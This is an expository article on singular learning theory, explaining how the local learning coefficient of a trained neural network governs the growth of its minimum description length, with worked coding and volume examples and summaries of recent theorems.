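# The local learning coefficient and the shortest description of a trained neural network

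## What does it mean to describe a trained network in a number of bits?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. A training algorithm changes them little by little until the network's outputs fit a body of data. Researchers usually write w for the full list of weights, d for the number of weights, and w* for the setting at which training ends. In a large language model, d is in the billions, and a copy of the network is a file that lists every weight at a fixed precision.

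Such a file usually holds more information than necessary. Engineers can round the weights to a few bits each, or delete some of them, and the network often works almost as well as before. How far a network can be compressed is partly an engineering question and partly a mathematical one. Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed, assigns a trained network a number called the local learning coefficient (LLC) and relates it to the length of a coded message. Explaining this relation requires some information theory, starting with the fact that a probability and a code length are the same quantity on two scales.

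### From probabilities to code lengths

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Multiplying the probabilities of a text's successive tokens gives the probability of the whole text. Each setting of the weights therefore defines one probability distribution, p_w, and an architecture with unspecified weights defines a family of distributions. In statistics, "model" means the whole family, whereas in machine learning it often means a single trained network. The difference matters for coding because a single distribution, unlike a family, determines a code, as Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*

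A code gives each symbol a string of 0s and 1s, called its codeword. In a prefix code, no codeword is the beginning of another, so a receiver can split a long run of codewords without separators between them. This requirement limits how many codewords can be short. A codeword of length ℓ begins a fraction 2^−ℓ of all infinite strings of 0s and 1s, and in a prefix code no two codewords can begin the same string. The fractions therefore add up to at most 1, which is Kraft's inequality, Σ 2^−ℓ(x) ≤ 1. Conversely, any list of whole-number lengths that satisfies the inequality belongs to some prefix code. So for every distribution p there is a prefix code that uses −log₂ p(x) bits, rounded up to a whole number, for the symbol x, and every prefix code corresponds in the same way to a distribution. In *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, Grünwald calls this correspondence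 the most important observation of the tutorial.

Take a source that emits four symbols with unequal frequencies:

| Symbol | Probability | −log₂ of the probability | Codeword |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| b | 1/4 | 2 | 10 |
| c | 1/8 | 3 | 110 |
| d | 1/8 | 3 | 111 |

The message "abad" becomes 0100111, which can be decoded in only one way. The average length per symbol is ½·1 + ¼·2 + ⅛·3 + ⅛·3 = 1.75 bits. Someone who didn't know the frequencies would probably give each symbol two bits, the code for a uniform distribution, and so use 0.25 bits per symbol more than necessary.

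This extra length, averaged per symbol, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(q‖p) = Σ q(x) log [q(x)/p(x)], where q is the distribution that generates the data and p is the one used to build the code. In the example, it is exactly 0.25 bits. The divergence is never negative, so no code is shorter on average than the one built from q. Real probabilities are seldom powers of two, but a sender can encode a whole sequence at once, and then rounding adds at most one bit to the entire message.

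Language models train on the same quantity. Their usual training objective, the cross-entropy loss, is the average of −log p_w(x) over the data, in other words the average code length per token for a sender who uses the network as the code. The lowest value it can take is the entropy of q, and whatever lies above that is the divergence D(q‖p_w). The excess loss K(w) measures the same kind of surcharge from a different starting point: it is the loss at w minus the loss at the reference setting w*, averaged over the data distribution. When the network at w* reproduces q exactly, K(w) and D(q‖p_w) coincide. (Theorists mostly use natural logarithms and count in nats; one nat is about 1.44 bits.)

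### Paying for the weights

This assumes that the receiver already has the network. If the receiver knows only the architecture, the sender has to transmit the weights as well. The message then consists of a description of a distribution p, followed by the data encoded using p. In the four-symbol example, suppose that stating the unequal frequencies takes 20 bits. Each symbol then takes a quarter of a bit less than it would with the uniform code, so 80 symbols make up for the 20 bits. With fewer symbols, the uniform distribution gives the shorter message.

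The minimum description length (MDL) principle turns this trade-off into a rule for statistics, which is to prefer the hypothesis that makes the total message shortest. Jorma Rissanen introduced it in 1978, in a paper that also analysed the two-part code, according to Grünwald and Roos (2019), in *Minimum Description Length Revisited*. Chris Wallace and David Boulton had arrived at a closely related principle ten years earlier. To judge a two-part code one compares its length with what a sender who knew the true distribution would have needed. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, write this difference, the redundancy, as

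R_n = (length of the description of p) + Σ log [q(x_i)/p(x_i)],

where the sum runs over the n data points. The first term is the cost of the weights and the second the cost of their being slightly wrong.

Geoffrey Hinton and Drew van Camp brought the idea to neural networks in 1993, in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*. In their set-up, the sender sees inputs and correct outputs, while the receiver sees only inputs. The sender trains a network, transmits its weights, and then transmits the corrections that turn the network's outputs into the right ones. If both sides agree to code every weight to the same fine tolerance under a fixed bell curve around zero, the weights take a fixed number of bits plus an amount proportional to the sum of their squares. Minimising the whole message then amounts to weight decay, a penalty on large weights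 that was already in common use. Hinton and van Camp go on to argue that a uniform tolerance wastes bits, because the predictions hardly depend on the exact values of some weights. The sender can state those weights very roughly, which shortens the first part of the message and lengthens the second only a little.

The weights have a definite length in bits only at a fixed precision, and the right precision depends on how much rounding them increases the loss.

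### Half a logarithm per parameter

For well-behaved models, the best precision follows a simple rule. For example, a sender may need to describe n tosses of a coin with unknown bias. The best-fitting bias is the observed fraction of heads, which the sender must round to some grid. Rounding that shifts the bias by a small amount s lengthens the data part by about ½·n·I·s², where I, the Fisher information, measures how sharply the distribution responds to the parameter (for a fair coin, I = 4). There is no first-order term because the fit is best at the observed fraction.

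With a grid spacing of 1/√n, rounding shifts the fraction by at most half that spacing, which for a near-fair coin adds at most about half a nat to the data part, however many tosses there are. The grid has about √n points, so naming one takes log √n = ½ log n nats. For a million tosses, that is a thousand grid points and 10 bits. A grid with spacing 1/n would take 20 bits and save at most that half nat. A coarse grid of about 32 points would take only 5 bits, but rounding to it could add up to 500 nats to the data part. A spacing of about 1/√n is best because a fraction estimated from n tosses typically differs from the true bias by an amount of order 1/√n, so finer digits reflect only chance.

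With d parameters the cost is d times as large, and the total message comes to

−log p(data at the best-fitting w) + (d/2) log n + a constant.

For such models the redundancy also grows as (d/2) log n, because the best-fitting distribution typically gives the data a shorter code length than the true one does, by an amount that does not grow with n.

The ½ does not depend on this particular grid. Grünwald and Roos show that the same leading term appears for several quite different codes, including the prequential code, in which the sender never states a parameter. The sender transmits the data item by item, coding each one with the distribution fitted to the items before it, and the receiver repeats the fitting at every step. Early predictions are poor because the d parameters have not yet been learned, and the extra bits this requires again average (d/2) log n if the data come from a distribution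 in the model. Yang and colleagues apply the prequential code to neural networks. They take the prequential length minus the length that the finally trained network would have needed, and prove that, on average and for networks that fit their training data almost perfectly, the difference is an upper bound on a description length of the trained weights. They also remark that description-length measures of a network's own complexity remain understudied, more than thirty years after Hinton and van Camp's work.

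The (d/2) log n rule requires a certain kind of model. Grünwald and Roos list exponential families (such as the coin-toss, normal and Poisson distributions), their curved relatives, and generalised linear regression, provided the best-fitting parameter stays away from the edge of its range. The loss must curve in every direction, but how strongly it curves affects only the constant term.

### Why neural networks do not fit the rule

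For a network with a billion weights trained on a trillion tokens, the leading term is about 20 bits per weight. This is more than the 16 bits each weight occupies in a common storage format, and far more than the few bits that engineers round weights to. The comparison is rough because it leaves out the constant, which may itself be large when d is a billion, and there is also a theoretical reason to distrust it.

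The classical theory assumes a regular model. Urdshals and colleagues call a model regular if different parameter settings always give different distributions and the Fisher information, which is a matrix when there are many parameters, is invertible everywhere. Invertibility ensures that every small change to the weights changes the distribution at a rate the data can detect. A model that doesn't meet these conditions is singular, and neural networks are singular in ways that are easy to demonstrate.

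The simplest example is a single hidden unit of the ReLU type, which passes positive inputs on unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. With incoming weight a and outgoing weight b, it contributes b·max(0, a·x) to the output. The settings a = 2, b = 3 and a = 6, b = 1 give the same function, as does every other pair of positive numbers with the product 6. Data can fix the product to within about 1/√n, but no amount of data can determine which pair with that product the network uses. The classical count includes ½ log n for each of the two weights, although a sender needs to include it only once, for the product. Every ReLU unit in a network has this freedom, provided that its incoming weights and its bias (a constant added to its input) all scale together.

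A dead unit is a more extreme case. Suppose a unit has 1,000 incoming weights, a bias and 1,000 outgoing weights, and the bias is so negative that the unit's input stays well below zero on all the data. Its output is then always zero, so the outgoing weights can take any values, and the incoming weights and bias can change somewhat, without changing the loss. The classical count assigns these 2,001 numbers ½ log n bits each. The number of bits they actually need does not grow with n, because the sender only has to tell the receiver that the unit is off. An unusual input outside these data might switch the unit on, and then its outgoing weights would matter, so a description length for the network is always relative to the data used to measure the loss.

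Such slack is called degeneracy, meaning that the weights can move in some directions with little or no change in loss. Rescaling and dead units create directions in which the loss does not change at all. If these were the only source of degeneracy, one could subtract them from d and apply the old formula to what remained. Subtraction is not enough in general, because the loss can also rise along a direction more slowly than any parabola. Specifying the weights along that direction then takes fewer bits than the classical theory predicts, but still takes some. The learning coefficient accounts for these intermediate cases because it measures how fast the volume of weight settings within a given excess loss shrinks as that excess goes to zero.

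### The file, the behaviour and the mechanism

Describing a network can mean describing quite different objects. One is the weight file, the exact list of numbers. The two ReLU units above compute the same function but have different files, so the length of a file depends as much on the storage format as on the network.

A message can also describe the network's behaviour, up to some tolerance ε in the excess loss. The receiver must be able to use it to build a predictor that is at most ε worse than the original, but need not recover the original weights. For the exact case, with no tolerance, *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) defines the description length of a function as the length of the shortest hypothesis that yields it, where a hypothesis is whatever the sender transmits in the first part of the message. All the rescaled copies of a network then have the same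 description length, that of the copy with the shortest description. With a tolerance, the sender may also choose among all the functions that are at most ε worse than the original.

The number of bits still depends on the language of the description. In the two-part codes above, the receiver already has the architecture, and the sender only specifies one network with that architecture. Kolmogorov complexity removes that restriction by taking the length of the shortest program in a general-purpose programming language that produces the object. As Grünwald explains, changing the language alters this length by at most a constant that does not depend on the object, but no algorithm can compute the length in general. A short program might produce a network's behaviour even if describing that behaviour with the network's own architecture takes many bits.

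A description can also cover the network's mechanism, the steps by which it gets from input to output. Two sorting programs can return the same list for every input even though one merges sorted halves and the other inserts items one at a time, so a complete description of their behaviour would not distinguish them. A statement about mechanism does not always determine behaviour either. Someone who learns that a certain part of a language model copies earlier words could not rebuild the model from that fact. An explanation can be compared with a code length only if a reader could use it to reconstruct the network's behaviour to a stated tolerance.

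The LLC seems relevant to explanations understood in that way. Urdshals and colleagues prove that, when the model contains the distribution that generates the data, there is a two-part code whose redundancy grows as λ log n, where the learning coefficient λ takes the place of d/2. The LLC is the version of λ for the neighbourhood of one trained setting w*. Urdshals and colleagues present their results as a path toward "rigorously evaluating the limits of model compression", but they do not claim that the LLC limits how short an explanation of a network's behaviour can be. The argument for that stronger claim is that the LLC sets the network's asymptotic description length, and an explanation that reconstructs the network's behaviour is itself a description. This argument requires that no code can do better than λ log n, whereas their theorem shows that some code attains it. It also requires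 a result about messages written in the weights of one architecture to hold for explanations in other forms, such as a computer program or a page of English.

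## What does the local learning coefficient measure?

The λ in λ log n describes how fast the volume of low-loss settings around a trained network shrinks with the tolerance ε. To make this precise, Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, draw a small ball B around w*, chosen so that no point in it has a lower loss than w* itself. The low-loss volume is then

V(ε) = volume of the set of w in B with K(w) ≤ ε.

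Watanabe proved that for a very broad class of loss functions this volume follows a single law as ε goes to zero:

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (−log ε)^(m−1).

Here c is a positive constant, λ is a positive rational number, and m is a positive integer. The exponent λ is the LLC at w*, also written λ(w*), and m is its multiplicity.

Picking out a region that fills a fraction f of the ball takes −log₂ f bits, like coding a symbol of probability f. By the volume law, when m = 1, halving the tolerance ε multiplies the volume by 2^−λ and so takes λ more bits. If λ is 1,000, going from a tolerance of 0.01 to 0.005 takes about 1,000 more bits, and so does going from 0.005 to 0.0025. The coefficient gives only this rate, and the number of bits needed to reach the first tolerance also depends on c and the size of the ball.

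### Four small examples

The volume is easy to calculate when the loss depends on only one or two weights. Let every weight range from −1 to 1, with w* at zero.

For K = u² + v², the low-loss region is a disc of radius √ε. For K = u², the second weight has no effect, and the region is a strip of width 2√ε and length 2. For K = u²v², the region is a cross along the two axes, where |uv| ≤ √ε. In one quadrant, the region includes every v when u is below √ε, which contributes an area of √ε. For larger u, it includes only values of v up to √ε/u, and integrating this bound from u = √ε to u = 1 adds √ε · ½ log(1/ε). For K = w⁴, with a single weight, the region is an interval of length 2ε^¼.

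| K | V(ε) | λ | m | Bits at ε = 0.0001 | Further bits to halve ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u² + v² | πε | 1 | 1 | 13.6 | 1.00 |
| u² (v has no effect) | 4√ε | ½ | 1 | 6.6 | 0.50 |
| u²v² | 4√ε + 2√ε log(1/ε) | ½ | 2 | 4.2 | 0.41 |
| w⁴ | 2ε^¼ | ¼ | 1 | 3.3 | 0.25 |

The strip and the cross have the same λ, but the cross is larger by a factor that grows with log(1/ε), which m = 2 accounts for. The effect of this factor on the number of bits needed to halve the tolerance fades slowly as ε shrinks. At ε = 10⁻¹², halving the tolerance still takes 0.47 bits, not 0.5. The limiting exponent can therefore be somewhat off at any tolerance that matters in practice.

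### Where the law comes from

The law rests on resolution of singularities, a theorem Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964. Around any zero of an analytic function (one that equals its Taylor series near each point), the theorem gives new coordinates in which the function is a product of powers of the coordinates, multiplied by a function that is never zero. The factor by which the change of coordinates scales volume has the same form.

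Once K has the form u₁^(2k₁) · … · u_d^(2k_d) and the stretching has the form |u₁|^h₁ · … · |u_d|^h_d, the coefficient λ is the smallest of the numbers (h_j + 1)/(2k_j), and m is the number of coordinates that attain that minimum. If the theorem uses several overlapping sets of coordinates, λ is the smallest value across all of them. The cross u²v² is already a product, and both numbers are ½, so λ = ½ and m = 2. For u²v⁴, an example from Lau and colleagues, the numbers are ½ and ¼, so λ = ¼. For the disc, the change of coordinates u = s and v = st turns u² + v² into s²(1 + t²) and stretches area by |s|, so λ = (1 + 1)/2 = 1, which matches the direct calculation.

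Smoothness alone would not be enough. For example, the function e^(−1/w²) is smooth but not analytic at zero. Its low-loss interval has length 2/√log(1/ε), which shrinks more slowly than any power of ε. Networks with tanh units satisfy the analytic condition, but ReLU networks need separate arguments because their units have a kink.

### When 2λ counts parameters

In a regular model, each of the d directions contributes a factor of √ε to the volume, so λ = d/2, as in the classical rule. Sometimes 2λ can be read as the number of parameters that a network uses. In an interview with Filan, *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, the mathematician Daniel Murfet describes a loss with ten weights that is a sum of eight squares near its minimum. Two weights are free, so λ = 8/2 = 4. Murfet adds that λ equals half the number of squares in such cases but is not defined that way.

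Reading the coefficient as a parameter count fails when the loss is flatter than a parabola in some direction but not completely flat. For w⁴, this reading gives half a parameter, although the one weight affects the loss. For u²v², it gives one parameter, but neither weight is redundant at the origin. Either weight can change without affecting the loss while the other stays at zero, but moving both raises the loss.

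In *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities*, Graziani (2026) works out when 2λ equals the number of weights minus the number of independent rescalings, for networks whose activation function raises its input to a fixed power. The result applies to target functions that no degenerate version of the architecture can produce. The equality holds if, at every weight setting that yields the target function, the network's rescalings are the only small changes that leave the function the same to first order. If any such setting away from the edge of the permitted range has another direction with no first-order effect, 2λ is strictly smaller.

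Second derivatives alone therefore cannot fix λ, but they do confine it. Let r be the rank of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss at w*. This is the number of independent directions in which the loss curves like a parabola. Then

r/2 ≤ λ ≤ r/2 + (d − r)/4.

The lower bound holds because each of the r curved directions limits the low-loss region to a width of order √ε. Even if the loss is constant along the other d − r directions, the volume is at most of order ε^(r/2). The upper bound holds because the loss rises no faster than a fourth power along those other directions. They have no second-order term, and a third-order term would make the loss negative on one side, which is impossible at a minimum. A small box with sides of order √ε in the curved directions and ε^¼ in the others therefore fits inside the low-loss region, even when the loss has mixed terms, and its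 volume gives the bound. The strip u² attains the lower bound, and w⁴ and u²v² attain the upper one.

Graziani quotes the upper bound in the equivalent form (d + r)/4, as a known result for excess losses that are sums of squares, and tightens it by first subtracting the number of rescaling directions from d. The bounds are informative when few directions are flat. But if a network has a billion weights and a Hessian of rank one million, almost all directions are flat, and the bounds only place λ between 500,000 and about 250 million.

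### What can change the coefficient, and what cannot

One function can have different coefficients at different weights. Graziani gives the example of a network with one hidden unit that raises its input to a power. If the unit squares its input, the output is b·a²·x², where a and b are the weights. Suppose the zero function fits the data best. The network computes it whenever a = 0 or b = 0, and the excess loss is proportional to a⁴b². Near a = 1, b = 0, the loss behaves like b², and the coefficient λ is ½. Near a = 0, b = 1, it behaves like a⁴, and λ is ¼. Both settings compute the same function, so the local coefficient is a property of a setting of the weights and its surroundings rather than of the function.

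The global learning coefficient is the smallest local one among all the settings that realise the target distribution, here ¼. This is because the flattest part of the landscape makes up nearly all of the low-loss volume as ε shrinks. The ball in the definition has to be small for the same reason. A ball around a = 1, b = 0 that reached as far as a = 0 would give ¼ instead of ½. The local coefficient is also defined at minima that are not global, where training may well end.

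The local learning coefficient stays the same under any smooth change of weight coordinates that has a smooth inverse. Lau and colleagues prove this by noting that such a change multiplies every small volume by a factor between two fixed positive constants. The bit count therefore shifts by a bounded amount, and the number of bits per halving of the tolerance stays the same. For example, measuring one weight in units ten times larger shifts the count by log₂ 10, about 3.3 bits, at every tolerance. Measures of flatness based on the size of the second derivatives do change under the rescalings of a ReLU network, which is a long-standing objection to them. The coefficient can change if the inverse is not smooth. Substituting w = s³, whose inverse is not smooth at zero, turns the loss w² into s⁶ and lowers λ from ½ to 1/6. Two architectures that compute the same functions can easily be related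 by such a substitution, and then their coefficients differ.

The coefficient also depends on the data. If the target in the one-unit example is 3x² instead of the zero function, λ is ½ at every setting that produces it. The distribution of the inputs can change λ too. A linear model with two weights, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, normally has λ = 1, but if x₁ and x₂ are always equal in the data, only the sum of the weights affects the loss, and λ drops to ½. The same network can therefore have different coefficients on computer code and ordinary prose.

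### From volume to data

Statisticians came to λ through a different quantity, the free energy. Start with a prior φ, a distribution over weight settings fixed before seeing data, and average over it the probability that each setting gives to n data points. The free energy F_n is minus the logarithm of that average. Watanabe's formula, in the local form that Lau and colleagues give, is

F_n = n·L_n(w*) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a remainder that stays bounded,

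where L_n(w*) is the average loss of the network at w* on the n points.

The volume law makes the formula plausible. A setting with excess loss K(w) gives the data roughly e^(−nK(w)) times the probability that w* does. Settings with K(w) well above 1/n therefore contribute almost nothing to the average, and those below 1/n contribute about as much as w*. The average is thus about the probability at w* multiplied by V(1/n), which is c·n^(−λ)·(log n)^(m−1), and taking minus the logarithm of the product gives the three terms. For a million data points, the strip u² adds 6.9 nats to the first term. The cross u²v² adds 6.9 − 2.6 = 4.3 nats, so the log log term is not always negligible.

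A rigorous proof also has to control the random difference between the loss on the sample and the loss on the whole distribution. Watanabe does this by assuming a condition called relatively finite variance, which limits how much the loss can vary between data points when its average excess is small. The condition holds whenever some setting of the weights reproduces the true distribution. Lau and colleagues say it is unclear how reasonable the assumption is for real data.

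The formula also describes a trade-off between accuracy and flatness. Suppose that one region of weights has a loss 0.001 nats per data point higher than another but a coefficient lower by 10. The extra loss adds 0.001·n to its free energy, and the smaller coefficient subtracts 10 log n. This less accurate region has the lower free energy until n reaches about 117,000, and a Bayesian learner would switch to the more accurate region at around that point. Lau and colleagues suspect that ordinary training also tends toward regions with low λ, but this has been proved only in the Bayesian case.

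### Which values are known

Finding λ exactly requires resolving the singularities of the particular loss. Hironaka's theorem guarantees that a resolution exists, but doesn't make it practical to find. In *Singular Learning Coefficients and Efficiency in Learning Theory*, Aoyagi (2025) points out that algebraic geometers have mostly studied these exponents over the complex numbers, where the values differ from those over the real numbers, and that the zeros of a network's excess loss are not isolated points. She studies three-layer ReLU networks and deep linear networks.

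Deep linear networks multiply their input by one matrix after another, with no nonlinear units in between. In 2024, Miki Aoyagi published a formula for their global coefficient that covers any number of layers and any widths. *Geometry of fibers of the multiplication map of deep linear neural networks* (2024) explains that the formula assumes the target is a linear map the network can represent. For L square matrices of width h and a target map of full rank, the formula gives λ = h²/2 at any depth, which is half the number of entries in the product matrix. If the target is zero, it gives λ = h²(L + 1)/(4L) whenever L divides h. In this second case, with h = 100, λ falls from 5,000 for one matrix to 3,750 for two and 3,125 for four, while the number of weights rises from 10,000 to 40,000. Lau and colleagues also found lower coefficients in deeper networks when they applied the formula to many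 randomly drawn architectures.

For nonlinear units, the best results concern networks with one hidden layer. *A Statistical Difference between Single-Layer Learning and Hierarchical Learning* (Watanabe, 2026) studies tanh units when the target is the zero function plus noise. With one input and one output, λ has an exact formula and is roughly half the square root of the number of hidden units. It is 5 with 100 hidden units and 50 with 10,000, although the larger network has 20,000 weights.

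Watanabe's main example is a network with 100 inputs, 100 outputs and 10,000 hidden units. If the input-side weights are frozen at random values and only the other million weights are trained, the model is regular and λ = 500,000. If all two million weights are trained, Watanabe gives an upper bound of about 13,737. He gets that number from a simplified formula that holds only for extremely wide hidden layers, and with 100 inputs, 10,000 units are not enough. The bound from which he derives the formula is 170,000 at these sizes. This is still well below the frozen network's 500,000, so he is still right that training twice as many weights lowers the coefficient.

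*Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) gives a more general bound that leads to the same 170,000. It covers a wide range of analytic activation functions and explains the bound as a shopping problem. The budget is the number of input-side weights on hidden units that the target doesn't need. The goods are the separate terms those units could add to the Taylor expansion of the output, and the price of a term is the power to which the input-side weights appear in it. Terms with higher powers stay tiny while the weights are small, so they constrain the weights less. In Watanabe's example the budget is 1,000,000. Buying all 10,000 terms at price 1 leaves 990,000. Because tanh has only odd powers, the next price is 3, so the remaining budget buys 330,000 more terms. The total of 340,000 is an upper bound on 2λ, so λ is at most 170,000.

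Kurumadani's bound agrees with the known exact values for networks with one input, but it can be too high. For two square linear layers of even width h and a zero target, the bound is h²/2, but the true coefficient is 3h²/8.

For models with two parameters, an algorithm now replaces case-by-case proofs. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara, 2026) starts from a polynomial with the same learning coefficient as K and plots each term x^a·y^b as the point (a, b). The algorithm attaches a copy of the positive quadrant to every point, takes the convex hull, and finds the point (δ, δ) where the diagonal enters it. In suitable coordinates, λ = 1/δ. The term u²v² gives the point (2, 2) and λ = ½, as before. In unsuitable coordinates, 1/δ can differ from λ. For example, (u − v)² gives 1/δ = 1, but its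 low-loss region is a strip and λ = ½. The algorithm detects such cases and changes coordinates, and the paper proves an upper bound on the number of changes needed.

Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues calculate the local learning coefficient for networks that reuse one 2×2 matrix, built from two parameters, in every layer and square the values between layers. At the parameter setting where the output is zero, the coefficient is 3/4 with one layer, and 1/4, 3/28, 1/20 and 3/124 with two, three, four and five layers. Researchers can use exact values like these to check the sampling methods they use on larger networks. Kurumadani leaves nonlinear networks with more than one hidden layer to future work. Lau and colleagues describe deep linear networks as the most realistic setting in which theoretical coefficients are available.

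## How does the coefficient enter the length of a message?

Suppose that some setting of the weights reproduces the data distribution q exactly. Then a sender can transmit n independent data points with a redundancy of

R_n = λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a remainder that stays bounded.

This is the main theorem of Urdshals and colleagues. The right-hand side has the same growing terms as Watanabe's free energy, but the free energy averages over all weight settings, while a two-part code must identify one distribution by name. The proof constructs a list of names that includes a short enough name for the right distribution.

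### Names whose length depends on volume

An architecture with continuous weights can represent infinitely many distributions, but the sender can identify only those on a list shared with the receiver. This list is called a grid. For a tolerance ε, it is a finite set of distributions chosen so that every distribution p in the model has a grid point p* with D(p‖p*) ≤ ε. Because the grid points are distributions rather than weight settings, all rescaled copies of a ReLU network round to the same grid point.

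To name the grid points, Urdshals and colleagues look at how much room each one takes up among the weights. Let W be the permitted range of weight settings, and let V be the volume of those settings whose distribution lies within ε of p*. The grid point p* gets the probability V/Vol(W) and therefore a name of length

log [Vol(W)/V].

A distribution that many weight settings produce gets a short name, and one that requires finely tuned weights gets a long name.

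A model of a coin with a single weight w shows the effect. Let w range from −1 to 1, and let the probability of heads be ½ + w²/4. At w = 0 the coin is fair, and small changes in w hardly matter because the excess loss rises as w⁴/8. If the allowed excess loss is ε = 10⁻⁶, any w from −0.053 to 0.053 is close enough to describe a fair coin. That interval is about 1/19 of the range, so specifying the fair coin takes 4.2 bits. A coin that lands heads 60% of the time needs w = 0.632 or w = −0.632, each to within about 0.002. These two intervals make up 1/228 of the range, so specifying this coin takes 7.8 bits. Each halving of ε adds a quarter of a bit for the fair coin and half a bit for the other, in line with their coefficients of ¼ and ½.

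A sender could instead give all the grid points names of equal length. With about 180 grid points at this tolerance, each name would take 7.5 bits. The volume-based code is more than three bits shorter than this for the fair coin and a fraction of a bit longer for the 60% coin. It has no advantage when the data come from a coin with no special relation to the architecture.

The saving depends on measuring volume in the weights themselves. Statisticians often use Jeffreys' prior instead, which is proportional to the square root of the determinant of the Fisher information and gives equal weight to equally distinguishable distributions. In the coin example it is roughly proportional to |w|, so the fair coin's name is about 8.5 bits long and each halving of ε adds half a bit. *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics* (2024) points out that,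 in general, Jeffreys' prior is zero at singularities and λ is at least d/2 under it. The low coefficients of neural networks therefore depend on using a code that measures simplicity by volume in the architecture's own weight space. Urdshals and colleagues choose such a code deliberately and describe the choice as following the model's implicit bias.

The names must satisfy Kraft's inequality, so the probabilities V/Vol(W) must add up to at most 1. In the coin example the regions around the grid points can be laid end to end, but in higher dimensions neighbouring regions overlap, and a weight setting in an overlap is counted more than once. Urdshals and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the probabilities are only approximate, and they rely on a careful choice of grid points. One way to complete the argument is to space the grid points far enough apart that no weight setting lies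 in more than N regions, where N does not depend on ε. Lengthening every name by log N then restores the inequality, and the extra length becomes part of the bounded remainder.

The code is a theoretical construction for proving that codewords of a certain length exist. To use it, the sender and receiver would both have to compute volumes over the entire weight space, which nobody can do for a large network.

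### How fine should the grid be?

To send a data set, the sender finds the distribution p̂ in the model that fits it best, rounds p̂ to the nearest grid point p*, transmits the name of p*, and encodes the data with p*. The redundancy then has three parts:

R_n = log [Vol(W)/V] + n·D(q‖p*) + a sampling term.

The first part is the length of the name for p*. The second is the expected length of n data points drawn from q when encoded with p*. The sampling term is the actual length of this data set when encoded with p*, minus that expected length.

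A finer grid makes the name longer and the misfit smaller. The best compromise is a tolerance proportional to 1/n, ε = a/n, for the same reason as in the coin tosses with unknown bias. Even without rounding, the best-fitting distribution p̂ differs from q by a divergence of order 1/n, because it fits random variation in the sample. Watanabe proved that this also holds for singular models. At ε = 1/n, rounding adds about one nat to the message over the whole data set, so a finer grid can save no more than that. If λ = 50, a tolerance 100 times smaller lengthens the name by 50·log₂ 100, or 332 bits, to save that nat.

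Now suppose the tolerance is g/n for some larger number g. The name becomes shorter by about λ log g nats, but rounding can add up to g nats to the data part. If g grows with n, this possible increase eventually exceeds the reduction, because g grows faster than log g. Urdshals and colleagues therefore use a tolerance of order 1/n.

The constant a still matters at any particular n. Minimising the sum of nε and −λ log ε gives ε = λ/n, so the best tolerance is wider for models with larger coefficients. With λ = 50, widening the tolerance from 1/n to 50/n shortens the name by 196 nats and adds at most 49 nats of rounding. The net saving of about 210 bits doesn't affect the theorem, because the growth rate stays the same, but it would matter to someone sending a file.

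The sampling term stays bounded because p* is close to q. Two nearly equal distributions assign nearly equal probabilities to each outcome, so the logarithm of their ratio is close to zero and its variance is proportional to D(q‖p*). When that divergence is of order 1/n, the sum over n data points has a variance of order 1. Urdshals and colleagues make this precise with Bernstein's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent random quantities. The inequality applies to a distribution fixed in advance, but p* depends on the sample. With a well-spaced grid, only a bounded number of points lie close enough to q to matter, so the bound can cover all of them at once.

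### Putting in the volume law

With ε = a/n, the second and third parts of the redundancy stay bounded, and only the length of the name grows. The volume law describes the volume around q, but V is the volume around p*, which changes with the sample and with n. V also uses the divergence in the opposite direction, from p_w to p*, so the volume law alone doesn't finish the proof.

Urdshals and colleagues close this gap by assuming that every distribution in the model gives each outcome a probability no lower than some fixed floor. The divergence between two such distributions is then at least half the squared distance between them, taken as lists of probabilities, and at most that squared distance divided by twice the floor. Reversing the direction of the divergence therefore changes it by at most a constant factor. The bounds also give a rough triangle inequality, so two distributions that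 are both close to q are close to each other. The region around p* therefore contains the region around q for a tolerance smaller by some constant factor, and lies inside the region around q for a tolerance larger by another constant factor. These factors do not depend on n, but they grow as the floor gets lower.

Changing the tolerance by a constant factor C changes the volume by about C^λ, and so changes the length of the name by λ log C, which does not depend on n. The volume law can therefore stand in for V:

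−log V = λ log(1/ε) − (m − 1) log log(1/ε) + a bounded term.

Substituting ε = a/n turns log(1/ε) into log n minus a constant, which gives the theorem. "Bounded" here means bounded in probability. The remainder is random, but for any chosen probability below 1, there is a fixed limit that the remainder stays within with at least that probability, however large n becomes.

For a million data points, a regular model with 1,000 weights has λ = 500, and the leading term is 500·log₂ 10⁶, or about 9,970 bits. For a singular model of the same size with λ = 50, the leading term is about 1,000 bits, or about one bit per weight instead of ten. A multiplicity of 2 would shorten the message by 3.8 bits.

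These figures include only the leading term of each message's length. For regular models the next terms are known. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (Troiani and Murfet, 2026) quotes a formula for the Bayesian version in which log(n/2π) replaces log n. With 1,000 weights, the 2π alone removes about 1,330 bits, and the Fisher information and the prior contribute further terms. It is safer to compare how the lengths grow, because the constants don't affect growth. Ten times as much data adds about 1,660 bits to the regular model's message and 166 bits to the singular one's.

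The λ in the theorem is the global learning coefficient, because V includes every weight setting in W with nearly the right distribution. To get the local coefficient at a trained setting w*, the sender and receiver can agree to use only weights in the small ball around w*. If w* reproduces q, the same derivation gives λ(w*) log n. The global coefficient is the smallest of the local ones, so this restriction can increase the leading term but cannot reduce it.

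### The Bayesian code that came first

Watanabe had already derived the growing terms in 1999, in *Algebraic Analysis for Non-Regular Learning Machines*, for a quantity called the stochastic complexity. This is the free energy minus the length of the data under the true distribution, averaged over data sets. According to *Spherical Minimum Description Length*, Rissanen coined the term for the code length of a single distribution that compresses every data set almost as well as the best member of the model would.

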